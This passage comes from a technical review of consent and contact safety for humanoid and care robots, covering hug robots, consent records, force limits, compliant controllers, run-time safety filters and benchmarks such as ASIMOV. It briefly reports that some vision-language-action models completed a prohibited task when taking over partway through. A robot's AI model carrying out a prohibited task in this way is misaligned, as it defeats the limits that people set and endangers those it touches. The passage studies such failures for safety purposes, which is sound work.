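The learning method fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it picks the objective with the highest expected reward plus a bonus for uncertainty, so it also tries objectives it has little data on. The reward rises when the ranking favours the body part the person complained about and falls when a force exceeds its limit. The process took 52 seconds on average, and about 30 once the robot had learned more about the person's preferences.

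In a simulated bed bath, PrioriTouch exceeded the limits less often than either a fixed ranking or a method that reacted to the worst violation. The team then compared it with the worst-violation method on eight people without visible mobility limitations, who lay still while the robot wiped ground coffee off an arm and a leg. Seven of the eight preferred PrioriTouch. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.06 against 2.53 for performing the task, 4.82 against 4.65 for comfort and 4.65 against 4.59 for safety. The differences in comfort and safety are too small to mean much with eight people.

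A more basic limitation of PrioriTouch is that people can ask only for more or less force. They cannot tell the system never to touch a particular region, and the robot resumes the task after each complaint. PrioriTouch adapts how hard the robot presses, but a robot also needs a way to find out whether it may touch the person at all.

### Asking for a hug and ending it

Hugging robots deal with permission more directly. *The Six Hug Commandments* (Block, Christen and colleagues, 2021) proposes that these robots should be soft, warm and about the size of an adult, notice when someone approaches, fit their embrace to the person's body, and let go when the person wants. The paper's robot, HuggieBot 2.0, stops closing each arm joint when that joint meets a set resistance. It lets go when the person takes their hands off its back or leans back against its arms.

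In a test with 32 people, a robot's hugs seemed more natural and enjoyable when it adapted to the person's body size. Letting people decide when the hug ended did not significantly improve the ratings, although 17 of the 32 said they preferred it. Average ratings are still a poor reason to leave out this control, because it matters most to someone who wants the robot to let go.

HuggieBot 2.0 began a hug when its camera detected someone walking towards it from about 2.45 metres away, and only then asked, "Can I have a hug, please?" *HuggieBot* (Block, 2021) describes a better sequence for the next version, in which the robot opens its arms, asks, and waits as long as necessary for the person to walk up before closing its arms. The change was partly meant to fix awkward timing, but it also lets people decline by staying where they are.

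Consent to a hug does not cover every place a robot might put its hands. In another study with 32 people, seven complained that the robot's hands were too close to their neck or on their buttocks. The next version of the robot therefore estimates a person's height and adjusts its arms.

Getting free can also take some strength. To make HuggieBot 3.0 let go by leaning back, a person has to apply a torque of 20 newton metres at one of its joints, or 40 while the robot is squeezing or patting them. Half a metre from the joint, this takes a push of 40 or 80 newtons. A frail person might not manage this, so a robot should also let go when someone asks it to. These studies also don't show how well the robot handles refusal, because all the participants had volunteered for an experiment about hugging robots.

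### Negotiating contact through movement

The dancers in the study by Benford and colleagues negotiated contact without words. One dancer moved a robot arm by hand while a second arm copied the movement beside another dancer. In one session, a dancer's back touched the robot, and the person at the emergency stop almost ended the session. The dancer enjoyed it, however, and compared the arm to a human partner who leads clearly.

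On another occasion, the team accidentally played back a movement on the wrong arm while a dancer was resting on cushions nearby. People exchanged worried glances for several seconds before the operator stopped the arm close to the dancer's thigh. The dancer later explained that someone sitting back has not chosen to take risks as a performer has. Permission had ended with the dance, although nobody had said so. The safety cushions may also have made it harder for the dancer to get away.

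Benford and colleagues call their approach somatic safety, because people learn and practise safety through their bodies as well as by reasoning. They suggest that a robot should resist gradually as it nears a limit instead of freezing without warning, and that handles could help people hold it or push themselves away. The dancers had more than a year of workshops to learn how the arms moved, so these ideas suit a rehabilitation robot that someone uses every week better than a robot that a shopper meets for ten seconds.

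### How people can give and withdraw permission

Legal categories can help separate different kinds of permission. In *When Exceptions Are the Norm* (Sarathy, Arnold and Scheutz, 2019), the strongest kind is actual consent, which a person can express in words or by their behaviour. When a head waiter asks "May I?" and a guest holds out their arms, the waiter may take the guest's coat but may not search them. A robot cannot rely on people to infer the rest of the question correctly, so it should name the action and the body part when it asks.

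Asking works particularly well when the person makes the contact. In *Effects of Robotic Touch on Older Users During Walking Guidance* (Leven, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026), a wheeled humanoid offered its arm to 24 healthy people aged 68 to 88, asked them to take hold, and waited until they did. Participants walked closer to the robot and reported more trust and comfort when they held its wrist or rested their forearm on its arm. However, an experimenter steered the robot, and the participants had agreed to the study beforehand. In an earlier study that the paper cites, three of four nursing-home residents chose to walk without touching the robot.

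An announcement is useful once someone has agreed to a task. A robot washing a patient can say which arm it will wipe next and pause for an objection. An announcement alone is not enough for a stranger, who may not hear it or know how to object.

Robots can also look for signs of interest. Meng and Cruz (2026), in *Initiation Safety*, argue that a robot needs separate authorization before its first social act that is hard to undo, such as a greeting or an uninvited grasp. Their robot turns its head after brief eye contact, turns its body if the person keeps paying attention, and speaks only if the signs of interest remain strong enough. In a replay of one recorded encounter, it spoke after about 10 seconds, compared with 3 for a system without these steps. Meng and Cruz have so far applied the method only to greetings and have yet to run their planned user study.

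Attention is weaker evidence that someone is willing to be touched than that they are willing to talk, since a person may watch a robot closely because they are afraid of it. Signs of withdrawal deserve more weight. A robot should stop when a person steps back, turns away or pulls their arm free, even if they may only be stretching, because an unnecessary stop loses a few seconds, while missing a refusal means touching someone against their will.

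People who use a robot every day may prefer standing consent, which covers a task for a limited time. Haklidir (2026), in *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, proposes a record that a robot can check before it acts. The record lists the person, the permitted actions, the rooms or body regions, the start and end times, and any exclusions. It also states whether the robot may pass the permission on to another robot, which it may not do by default.

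Haklidir proposes that a robot ask for consent again when a score between 0 and 1 exceeds a threshold. The score rises when an action is hard to undo, the consent is old or vague, or the task has passed through several robots. In one example, a third robot brings medicine to a patient who agreed to "daily care" three hours earlier. The score is 0.495 and the threshold is 0.45, so the robot asks again. The score's weights and the threshold are illustrative and untested.

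The proposal also requires fresh consent for any physical contact with a vulnerable person, whatever the score. Asking for consent makes sense for each new task but not for each movement. If the person says yes to "Shall I help you put on your shirt?", that can cover both sleeves, provided they can stop the robot at any point.

A robot must sometimes keep holding a person while it stops a task. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a patient changes their consent while a system is monitoring them outdoors. The system may no longer do the tracking that its monitoring goal requires, so the controller gets stuck. The same conflict would be dangerous if a robot had lifted someone halfway out of a chair. Every task therefore needs a safe way to end early, such as lowering the person back onto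 the seat before releasing them.

### When a simple yes or no is not enough

Bystanders have not agreed to be touched, and the robot does not know their history. Rischer and Bußmann (2026), in *Designing Touch for Trauma-Informed Social Robots*, argue that touch for people with post-traumatic stress disorder must be transparent, respect their autonomy and avoid triggers. A therapist can discuss triggers with a patient, but a robot in a station cannot tell which travellers have them.

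Children can show what they want but usually lack the legal capacity to consent, as Sarathy and colleagues note. A robot helping a child put on a coat should stop if the child pulls away, even if a parent has allowed the help, because putting on a coat is not urgent. A child who grabs or hugs a robot has not invited it to grab or hug back, so the robot should keep still unless that would trap the child's fingers.

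Dementia makes memory and capacity uncertain. A resident may agree to a wash in the morning and be frightened by it an hour later. *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (2026) recommends plain language and repeated consent checks for trials with people who may lack capacity. The same practice suits everyday care too. A legal representative could approve washing in general, but whether it happens at a given time would depend on the resident's behaviour. If the resident keeps resisting, a human carer should take over, because a robot that asks every two minutes will eventually wear some people down. Caregivers in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) raised similar concerns about informed consent from psychiatric patients.

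In an emergency there may be no time to ask permission. Sarathy and colleagues describe a passer-by who breaks a child's arm while pushing the child out of the path of traffic. The law can presume consent here because the person would probably have agreed. This reasoning does not justify a robot ignoring someone who is able to refuse. The care robot in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) calls for help when it finds a person on the floor, unless that person objects.

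A clear yes can be misleading when the person depends on the robot. Someone who cannot reach the toilet without it may accept being held in a way they dislike because the alternative is worse. The HRI Value Compass design guide *Agency* warns about small, repeated moments that weaken a person's ability to decide, as well as about outright coercion. Consent means little if refusing the robot's touch would leave the person without care, so the robot should offer a real choice, for example between its left and right arm, or between its help and a human carer's.

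### A worked contact rule

The rule below is an illustration and does not come from any standard. The robot may make a planned contact only if every field allows it, and it does not touch anyone if any field is uncertain. Separate limits still apply to accidental contact. The force limits for catching someone are the clamping limits in ISO/TS 15066.

| Field | Helping a known person stand | Getting a stranger's attention in a shop | Catching a person who falls |
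|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Support while standing up | Social touch | Preventing injury |
| Body region | The person's hand and forearm | None | Back or upper arms |
| Permission | Standing consent, plus an offer that the person accepts by taking hold | None | Presumed, unless the person has refused |
| Force and duration | Up to 140 N, applied gradually, until the person is steady | No contact | Up to 210 N on the back or 150 N on an upper arm, until the person is steady or seated |
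| Approach speed | At most 0.10 m/s within reach | Robot stands still, at least 2 m away | Hands already touching the person or a few centimetres away |
| Stopping condition | The person objects or pulls away: lower them to the seat, then release | The person turns away or ignores a second call | The person is steady, or the robot is about to fall |

To help someone stand, the robot holds out its forearm and the person takes hold. The robot approaches slowly because a seated person's face is close to its hands. The force limit allows it to support about a fifth of an adult's weight.

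The robot also has to stay upright. A person leaning on its arm with 140 newtons, 40 centimetres in front of its toes, produces a tipping moment of 56 newton metres. A 65-kilogram robot whose centre of mass is 10 centimetres behind its toes can resist about 64. The margin is so small that a sudden pull could bring the robot down on the person. The rule therefore permits this help only if the robot has a firmer stance or a wider base.

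**Getting a stranger's attention.** The permission field rules out tapping a customer on the shoulder, however gently. The robot can instead stand where the customer can see it, speak and show a message on a screen. If the customer has left a wallet behind and notices none of this, the robot can call a member of staff, so the shop loses very little by following the rule.

**Catching a person who falls.** Permission is the easier part of this case, because most people would want to be caught. The difficulty is physical. Suppose a person who weighs 70 kilograms and is 1.7 metres tall tips over like a rigid pole, and the robot supports them 1.3 metres above their feet:

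force needed to hold the person = 70 × 9.81 × 0.85 × sin(angle of lean) ÷ 1.3

By this calculation, holding the person still takes about 78 newtons at a lean of 10 degrees and about 225 newtons at 30 degrees. The second figure is more than the rule allows on the back, and stopping the fall takes even more force. The lean grows from 10 to 30 degrees in less than 0.4 seconds. To cover half a metre in that time, the robot's hand would have to average at least 1.25 m/s, which is faster than the formula in ISO/TS 15066 permits for a knock to the chest.

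The robot's balance is an even tighter limit. A steady push of about 50 newtons at that height would tip over the 65-kilogram robot from the earlier example unless it leaned forward or took a step, so a robot that tried to catch a falling person could easily fall too. The rule therefore allows a stable robot to steady someone it is already supporting, but not to lunge at a stranger who has stumbled. It should instead keep clear of the stranger and call for help.

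### Where such a rule can go wrong

A robot that judges consent fairly accurately will still make many unwanted touches when few people want to be touched. Suppose 100 of 1,000 shoppers would welcome a handshake from a robot, and the robot judges 95 per cent of each group correctly. It shakes hands with 95 people who want it and 45 who do not, so about a third of its handshakes are unwelcome. Asking each person a clear spoken question would reduce these errors but not eliminate them.

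PrioriTouch starts from survey averages and corrects them after a complaint, so an unusually sensitive person may have to be uncomfortable before the robot adapts. A better way to start with a new user is to have a short conversation about where and how the robot may touch them, and to keep force limits low at first. Survey averages can help to choose the questions, but they should never override the person's answers.

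A good record of preferences is also sensitive, because it may reveal that someone has arthritis, was once assaulted or needs help with washing. Haklidir points out that European data protection law has special requirements for health data, which may apply when one care robot passes a task to another. The robot can store less by recording only the restriction, such as "Do not touch the left shoulder", and leaving out the operation that explains it. Strangers are a harder case, because the robot has to recognise them again, probably by their face, to respect a refusal for the rest of the day.

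Finally, each added factor multiplies the number of possible rules. Thirty-seven body regions, three purposes and five forms of permission give 555 combinations, even without force, speed or exceptions. In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) asked eight specialists, including a lawyer, an ethicist and a doctor, to write rules for systems that interact with people. A checking tool found 40 problems in their 233 rules, such as contradictions and gaps.

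The care robot described by Calinescu and colleagues has rules that can easily conflict. If a person on the floor objects to a call for help, the robot must wait four minutes before calling, but it must call within two minutes of a smoke alarm going off. When the alarm sounds one minute after the person objects, the robot cannot obey both rules. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling, but letting a fire override the objection would be simpler.

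Software can find such contradictions before anyone is hurt, but it cannot verify that the robot recognized a spoken "no" correctly or that a learned controller will follow the rule once the robot is moving.

### Never touching strangers first

A much simpler rule, that a robot never touches a stranger first, avoids most of these problems. The robot may offer an open hand and keep still, and the person may take it and let go. It does not close its hand or arms around them. A blind traveller who asks for guidance can hold the robot's forearm, as participants did in the study by Leven and colleagues.

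In the shop, the simple rule gives the same result as the worked rule without needing a consent detector, preference record or map of the body. It is also easier to test, because any deliberate contact the robot starts with a stranger is a fault, whatever its software inferred about the person's wishes.

The strongest objection is that a robot following the rule strictly would not pull a child out of the path of a car. But a robot with an exception for emergencies would sometimes grab a child who was in no danger, and a hard pull can break an arm. A robot should get the exception only after tests show that it recognises such emergencies reliably and prevents more injuries than it causes. Until then, it can shout a warning, which carries much less risk.

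The word "initiate" also needs a careful definition. Somabotics (2026), a British research project, reports that a workshop at a robotics conference discussed whether the field needs a shared vocabulary for touch that technology initiates. A robot that backs someone into a corner until they have to push past it has arguably started the contact, even though the person's hand moved first. The ban therefore needs accompanying rules on distance and blocked exits. The ban must also apply to remote operators, or people could get around it by controlling the robot themselves.

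The ban is the better default for robots among the public, because it prevents many unwanted touches and rules out few useful tasks. It would work poorly in a care home, where a resident may need a robot to wash her back or to steady her before she can ask. The more detailed rules are worth their complexity there, because the robot meets the same people every day and staff can correct its mistakes.

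## Keeping a learned controller within a contact rule

A contact rule protects people only if the robot follows it. The factory check works only for a known path, tool and set of contacts, but a general-purpose humanoid may be asked to fold towels one day and help someone out of the bath the next. Its maker has tested neither task in that home and may not have anticipated the second.

The software also changes after the sale. In July 2026, Google DeepMind released a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and spoken or written instructions into movement. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes it controlling an entire humanoid, legs included. A separate planning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, breaks a request into steps and passes them to the action model. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), an analysis on a software vendor's blog,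 reports that the previous planner came out in April 2026 and was due to shut down on 31 August. A robot approved with that planner would have needed a new one within about five months, and the new one might lead to different movements. The factory check is so slow that nobody is likely to repeat all of it after every update.

Developers instead try to control contact through the network's training, software that checks the robot while it moves, and the model's interpretation of its instructions.

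### Compliance learned in training

Networks that make humanoids copy human movements are usually trained to resist pushes. This helps the robot stay on course, but someone trying to get out of its hug has to overcome the force of its motors. In *GentleHumanoid*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a controller for the Unitree G1 that lets the robot's arms give way instead.

The training uses a simplified model in which two forces act on each shoulder, elbow and hand. The driving force pulls that point towards its place in the planned movement, like a spring with a damper:

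driving force = K_p × (target position − current position) + K_d × (target velocity − current velocity)

The interaction force imitates contact with a person or object, using another spring:

interaction force = K × (anchor position − current position)

When the robot presses against something, the spring's anchor stays where the contact began, so the resistance grows as the robot presses further. To imitate a person pulling the robot's arm, the software takes the anchor from a recorded human posture, so the hand, elbow and shoulder move together as they would in a real arm. Training varies the spring's stiffness over a fifty-fold range, picks new contacts every five seconds, and rewards the network for moving as the springy model would.

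The driving force would grow the further someone held the arm from its target, so the team capped it. During training the cap varies between 5 and 15 newtons, and the network receives the current value as an input. An operator can therefore set a low cap for a hug and a higher one for firmer support without retraining the robot.

Lu and colleagues compared this controller with one trained without outside forces and one trained against forces of up to 30 newtons on the hands:

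| Test | GentleHumanoid | Trained without outside forces | Trained against strong forces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated escape from a hug, force at the hand | About 10 N | Above 20 N | Above 13 N |
| Same test, elbow and shoulder | 7–10 N | 15–20 N | 15–20 N |
| Real robot, force needed to move the wrist | 5–15 N, with the cap at 10 N | 24.59 N peak | 51.14 N peak |

On the real robot, the controller trained against strong forces was the stiffest of the three. Training a robot with pushes does not make it gentle if the training rewards it for resisting them. GentleHumanoid also kept its forces bounded when hugging a deliberately misaligned mannequin, while the other controllers produced higher, less predictable forces or could not sustain the hug.

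Training does not guarantee that the controller will stay under the cap. The penalty for excessive force starts 10 newtons above the cap, so with a 5-newton cap the network can reach 15 newtons before it loses any reward. On the real robot, forces sometimes exceeded the cap by 1 to 3 newtons. These overshoots are small compared with the force limits in ISO/TS 15066, but the margin for pressure is narrower. The team calculates that 15 newtons on a quarter of a square centimetre produces 60 N/cm², which is half the clamping limit for the most sensitive point on the chest and more than twice the 28 N/cm² that the stricter draft, ISO/DTR 21260, allows for frequent sustained contact.

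The first impact is a bigger gap, because the cap limits how hard the motors pull but not the arm's momentum. According to the spring model in ISO/TS 15066, an arm with an effective mass of 2 kilograms that hits a chest at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 109 newtons after 14 milliseconds. The network sends new joint targets every 20 milliseconds, so the peak can pass before it responds.

The caps are also too low for heavy work. Lu and colleagues demonstrated a robot helping someone stand up, but in training they limited the total outside force on the robot to 30 newtons, about 4 per cent of the weight of a 70-kilogram person. Such a robot can guide someone whose legs are strong enough, but it would give way under someone who needs to be held up.

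### Limits that act while the robot moves

A network can behave badly in situations unlike its training, so the robot needs checks that run alongside it. Pagliarani and colleagues propose a framework for trustworthy robots that expresses a force limit as a margin:

ρ = 1 − F ÷ F_max

F is the contact force and F_max is the limit for that person, body part and task. With a limit of 140 newtons, a force of 105 newtons gives a margin of 0.25 and 154 newtons gives −0.1. Pressure, energy or distance can replace force in the same formula.

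By the time the measured margin falls below zero, the robot has already exceeded the limit, so it has to predict the lowest margin that each possible action would produce. Because predictions are uncertain, Pagliarani and colleagues use a cautious lower bound, L_α, chosen so that the actual margin falls below it in at most a fraction α of validation trials. The robot may take an action only if this bound is above zero. Otherwise it switches to a fallback its designers defined in advance.

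Suppose the robot predicts that a supporting push will reach 90 newtons, but more than 130 newtons in the worst 5 per cent of cases. On the chest, where the clamping limit is 140 newtons, the bound is 1 − 130 ÷ 140 = 0.07, so the robot may push. On the abdomen, where the limit is 110 newtons, the bound is −0.18, so the robot must do something else. If a thick cardigan hides whether the hand will land on the chest or the abdomen, the robot must use the abdomen's limit.

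An α of 5 per cent would be far too loose for daily use. If a robot made 200 contacts a day with the bound just above zero, it could exceed the limit in ten of them and still meet its specification.

A safety filter enforces such limits between the network and the motors. It lets a permitted action through and replaces a forbidden one, typically with the closest permitted alternative. Pagliarani and colleagues warn that a filter acting only at the boundary may intervene abruptly or find no permitted action, especially if the planner keeps proposing unsafe movements. They recommend building the limits into the planner as well. Any mathematical guarantee depends on accurate models of contact and injury, adequate sensing, fast enough computation and strong enough motors. For compliant controllers, the guarantees usually concern stability or energy, and neither is an injury limit.

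The fallback also has to work partway through a task. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) reports that several models trained to avoid a prohibited task from the start still completed it when they took over partway through. The proposed remedy, SAFI, teaches the robot to hold its position. With SAFI, the robot rarely completed the prohibited task and had no recorded drops or falls on the simulated tasks tested. Holding still is suitable when the robot is holding a wine bottle, one of the paper's examples, but wrong when it is gripping the wrist of someone trying to get away.

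Software of this kind is not automatically a safety-rated function. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says the company's models are designed to stop work when a person enters the robot's operating area, but that this feature is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. A better design would put a few simple limits, such as maximum joint speed and torque, in a separate safety controller that the network cannot override. An engineer can test those limits without knowing what tasks the owner will give the robot.

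Simple limits are crude. A controller that allows 140 newtons so that the robot can help someone stand also allows that force against a face, where the limit is 65 newtons. Lowering the torque limit in the legs could make the robot fall. The separate controller can prevent the worst forces, but the finer limits still depend on software that recognises body parts and tasks.

### Written rules and tests of judgement

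A model that understands language can also follow rules about meaning, such as "Do not touch anyone who has refused". Developers call a written set of such rules a robot constitution. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes ways to generate these rules and amend them automatically so that a model's judgements agree better with the ASIMOV benchmark. The rule about refusal is easy to write but harder to follow, because the model has to recognise a refusal in what it sees and hears, and remember it.

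Some tests use rules that hardly need a language model. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) tests language models that direct a robot alongside people after reading five numerical rules based on ISO 10218-2. One rule reduces the maximum speed to 30 per cent when a person is less than a metre away, which ordinary code can enforce more reliably. Language models are useful for applying rules that depend on context, but the benchmark leaves those for a planned extension.

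Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, introduced a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts:

| Part | Items | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 319 written scenarios | Judge the likely injury, its severity and the effect of a proposed action |
| Video | 287 generated videos | Recognise the danger and the last moment to prevent it |
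| Constraints | 164 images with a rule | Point to objects the robot can handle without breaking the rule |

None of the 164 constraint items tests touching a person, because the model only points to objects. The other 606 items are based on injury reports from US emergency departments. The benchmark has no separate score for contact with people, so it gives no figure for how well a model judges touch. It also largely omits dignitary harm, because someone whom a robot gropes gently does not usually go to an emergency department.

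In September 2025, the leading models identified the likely injury in more than 90 per cent of the written scenarios, but their best score for judging the effect of an action was 74 per cent. On the constraint items, they broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last moment to intervene within half a second of the correct time in 56 per cent of the videos, though half a second is a long time when someone is falling.

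Newer models do much better. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planner stopped a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Utomo reproduces the scores that Google published in July 2026:

| Model | Following safety instructions (%) | Human proximity, 1 m (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 | 97.9 | 93.0 |
| Opus 5 | 95.9 | 77.1 |
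| GPT 5.6 Sol | 91.4 | 83.4 |
| Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 | 47.2 | 51.1 |

The improvement from ER 1.6 to ER 2 is good news, but it also shows how much an update can change a robot's behaviour. The proximity score also needs some caution. Utomo notes that the planner's streaming service accepts only one image per second, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers more than the one metre tested.

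The proximity test rewards a robot for keeping away from people, so even a perfect score is no evidence that it can touch someone safely.

Google DeepMind's latest benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, covers a wider range of decisions. The company's *Evals* lists four abilities: refusing tasks that break operating limits, triggering protective stops, keeping the action model away from tasks it probably cannot do, and asking a person for help when something is unclear. Asking for help would also be useful when consent is unclear. But none of the four abilities concerns whether the robot touches the right person in the right place for a good reason. Utomo found no ASIMOV-Agentic scores in the launch announcement, which refers readers to a separate technical report.

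### "Help my grandmother out of her chair"

The three kinds of control depend on each other. For example, when a grandchild asks the robot to do something that involves touching their grandmother, the planner receives the request first and should identify her as the person the robot will touch. It has to ask for her permission and find out whether she can put weight on both legs. If she is asleep, in pain or shaking her head, it should not pass the task to the action model.

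The planner's terms of use may rule out the task. Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), tells users not to use the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare and other settings where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Helping a frail person stand fits that description, even at home.

Suppose the grandmother agrees and takes hold of the robot's forearm. Trained compliance lets the arm move with her when she shifts in her seat, and softens the contact if the robot's elbow accidentally presses against her side. But a cap of 15 newtons is about a ninth of the 140 that the worked rule in the previous section allows for this task. An operator can't just enter 140, because the network was never trained with a value that high. The developers would have to retrain it for firmer support and check that it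 was still gentle elsewhere.

As she rises, the run-time monitor measures 120 newtons on her forearm, a margin of 0.14. Then her knee gives way, and the monitor predicts 170 newtons, a margin of −0.21. A filter that limits only force would make the robot yield, and she would fall. The fallback must instead lower her to the seat, even if this briefly puts more force on her forearm than the rule allows, because a bruised forearm is better than a broken hip. The designers have to make this choice in advance.

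The grandmother also has to know when the lift will begin. Besides low forces, Pagliarani and colleagues' framework requires that people be able to anticipate what the robot will do and understand accurately what it can do. They distinguish predictable motion, which matches what someone expects when they know the goal, from legible motion, which reveals the goal early. An exaggerated reach may make the goal clearer but the movement less predictable. They are particularly concerned about users who trust a robot too much after many uneventful handovers. After a month of successful lifts, the grandmother might put her full weight on an arm designed to carry a fifth of it.

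The table shows which failures each kind of control could catch:

| Failure | Trained compliance | Run-time limits | Judgement about meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has refused | No | No | Yes, if the model recognises the refusal |
| The robot's elbow presses on her ribs | Softens the contact | Yes, if the robot can sense it | Unlikely |
| The robot's hand swings towards her face | Too late for the first peak | Yes, if they limit the speed beforehand | Perhaps, by planning a slower approach |
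| She cannot stand on one leg | No | Only once the load rises | Yes, if the robot asks first |
| The robot gently takes hold of the wrong body part | No | Only if they include a check of the body region | Yes, if the model is watching the contact |

Several of these failures have only one reliable safeguard. Even where controls overlap, they may fail together. Three checks that each miss one dangerous case in 100 would all miss the same case only one time in a million if their failures were independent. But if a blanket hides the grandmother's arm from the camera, the planner and the run-time monitor may both misjudge where she is. A force sensor is valuable partly because it does not depend on the camera.

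Shared rules create a similar weakness. *LEASH* (2026) describes a safety layer that developers can add to almost any robot run by a foundation model. Its planner and three checking stages all use the same safety policy. This keeps them consistent, but if the policy omits a rule, none of them will apply it.

### A robot washes a simulated patient

Few tests yet measure both force and task success. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human–Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does both for bathing. A simulated robot touches, pushes or scrubs the forearm, upper arm or abdomen of a patient with soft tissue and joints that move under pressure. The team adjusted the simulation to match measurements from a robot arm pressing on a care-training manikin.

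A run passes the safety check if the robot completes the task, touches the correct region and stays below a force limit. The limits are 35 newtons for the arm and 21 for the abdomen, which is 35 per cent of the pain thresholds from the later Fraunhofer article. Each method had 140 runs:

| Method | Completed the task (%) | Also passed the region and force checks (%) | Median peak force (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
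| Language model choosing scripted movements | 72.9 | 56.4 | 19.48 |
| VoxPoser, which plans from a 3D map of the scene | 27.9 | 27.9 | 1.46 |
| π0.5, a vision-language-action model | 0.7 | 0 | 15.39 |

The language model with scripted movements completed 102 runs, but 23 of them failed the safety check. Twenty-two of those 23 stayed within the pain thresholds and failed only because the check used lower limits as a precaution. With the full thresholds as limits, 72.1 per cent of all runs would have passed. The lower limits are still important for patients who are more sensitive than the volunteers.

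VoxPoser was gentle enough to rank first on a benchmark that measured force alone, but it often failed to complete the task. It reached the forearm in 57 of 60 runs and completed the task in only 20 of those, mostly because its movements made too little progress.

The π0.5 model touched the patient in 30 runs, every time on the wrong part of the body. Its median peak force was below even the abdomen's limit, so a force limit alone would have allowed at least half of those touches. Region checks are meant to catch this failure. The result is weak evidence against vision-language-action models in general, because the team used π0.5 without training it for bathing. Better training would probably improve the result.

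The simulation also leaves out much of what makes care difficult, because the patient does not flinch, object or try to help. The team did not calibrate the upper arm separately. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, notes that resetting a simulation after a failure does not show that the robot could recover physically.

### Passing a benchmark and rare events

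A failed benchmark is often more informative than a passed one. If a robot touches the wrong body part in 30 out of 140 runs, that is enough evidence to keep it away from patients. If it makes no such mistake in 140 runs, its true error rate could still be substantial. He and colleagues calculate that zero successes in 140 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.7 per cent. The same calculation applies to injuries, so a robot that hurt nobody in 140 assisted baths might still hurt someone in one bath out of 37.

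By this method, showing that a robot causes serious harm in fewer than one in 10,000 assists takes about 38,000 trials with no serious harm. At five minutes each, those trials would take one robot 133 days of continuous testing, about as long as ER 1.6 was on the market. Even one in 10,000 may be too many, because 10,000 robots each helping someone up five times a day would then cause five serious injuries a day.

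The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Benchmark scores do not meet this condition, because developers choose the items. A robot with a proximity score of 93 per cent could fail to stop for fewer than 7 per cent of passers-by if the test contains many hard cases, or for more in a setting the test left out, such as a dark corridor. ASIMOV-2.0 also drops items on which human raters disagreed too much. That makes the scoring cleaner, but people often disagree about whether a touch is welcome.

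*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) reviewed benchmarks and found none that measures whether real robots do what real users want over several sessions. Rare failures may appear only in such use, when a battery runs low, a sleeve catches or the grandmother changes her mind halfway up. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing with blocked views, delays and unfamiliar conditions, and reporting extreme events separately, because one unexplained lunge can outweigh many normal trials. They also recommend reporting how often the predicted bound fails, how often the robot uses its fallback and how long it takes to recover.

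A good model score is not enough to determine what a particular robot may do in a particular place. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, makes this criticism of ASIMOV-Agentic. The criticism is fair because the same planner may control a light arm behind a counter or a 65-kilogram humanoid beside a bed.

The most practical answer is to let a robot touch people only in tasks that its maker has tested with the same body, software version and group of users. The robot could still invent tasks that involve no contact. An update would suspend the contact tasks until the robot had passed the tests again. Owners would lose some of the flexibility they paid for, and some would be annoyed when the robot refused to help a visitor out of a chair. But the maker would have a finite list of contacts to test, which is what made the factory check possible.

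## What standards and regulations require of robots among the public

A maker with a finite list of contacts to test also needs pass criteria. No published ISO standard sets force or pressure limits for robots among the public. From January 2027, European law will require makers to prevent dangerous contact and take account of psychological stress, but it sets no such limits.

### Industrial standards and closed doors

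The table lists the main safety standards and drafts from ISO's robotics committee that could apply to humanoids:

| Document | Robots and places covered | Limits on contact | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and -2 | Industrial robots in places closed to the public | Force and pressure, in an informative annex | Published in February 2025 |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public | None in the public summary | Committee draft in June 2026 |
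| ISO 25874 | Requirements common to industrial and service robots | None in the public summary | Working draft in April 2026 |
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | None | Current edition |
| ISO 13482, revision | Service robots in homes, shops and other public places | Clauses on contact, but no annex of limits in the 2024 draft | Final draft, unpublished in September 2026 |

ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (ISO 10218-2, 2025) does not cover service robots, consumer products, healthcare or the lifting of people, or hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access. A humanoid that helps a care-home resident out of bed therefore falls outside the standard for at least three reasons. Its maker may still use the standard's force limits, but cannot claim that ISO approved them for that resident.

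ISO 25785-1 is the closest match for a walking humanoid. According to ISO's proposal for the project, existing standards were not enough because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 excludes industrial uses. The new standard would fill this gap only for workplaces. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it also excludes robots whose speed and direction are entirely under an operator's control. It would therefore not cover a remote-controlled robot performer, even in a factory closed to the public.

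This division by place suits single-purpose machines better than general-purpose ones. A supermarket humanoid would come under ISO 25785-1 while carrying crates in the stockroom and ISO 13482 on the shop floor, even though its weight, software and tendency to fall would be the same. The maker could meet the stricter requirements everywhere, or give the robot a safety-rated function that changes its limits when it moves between the two areas.

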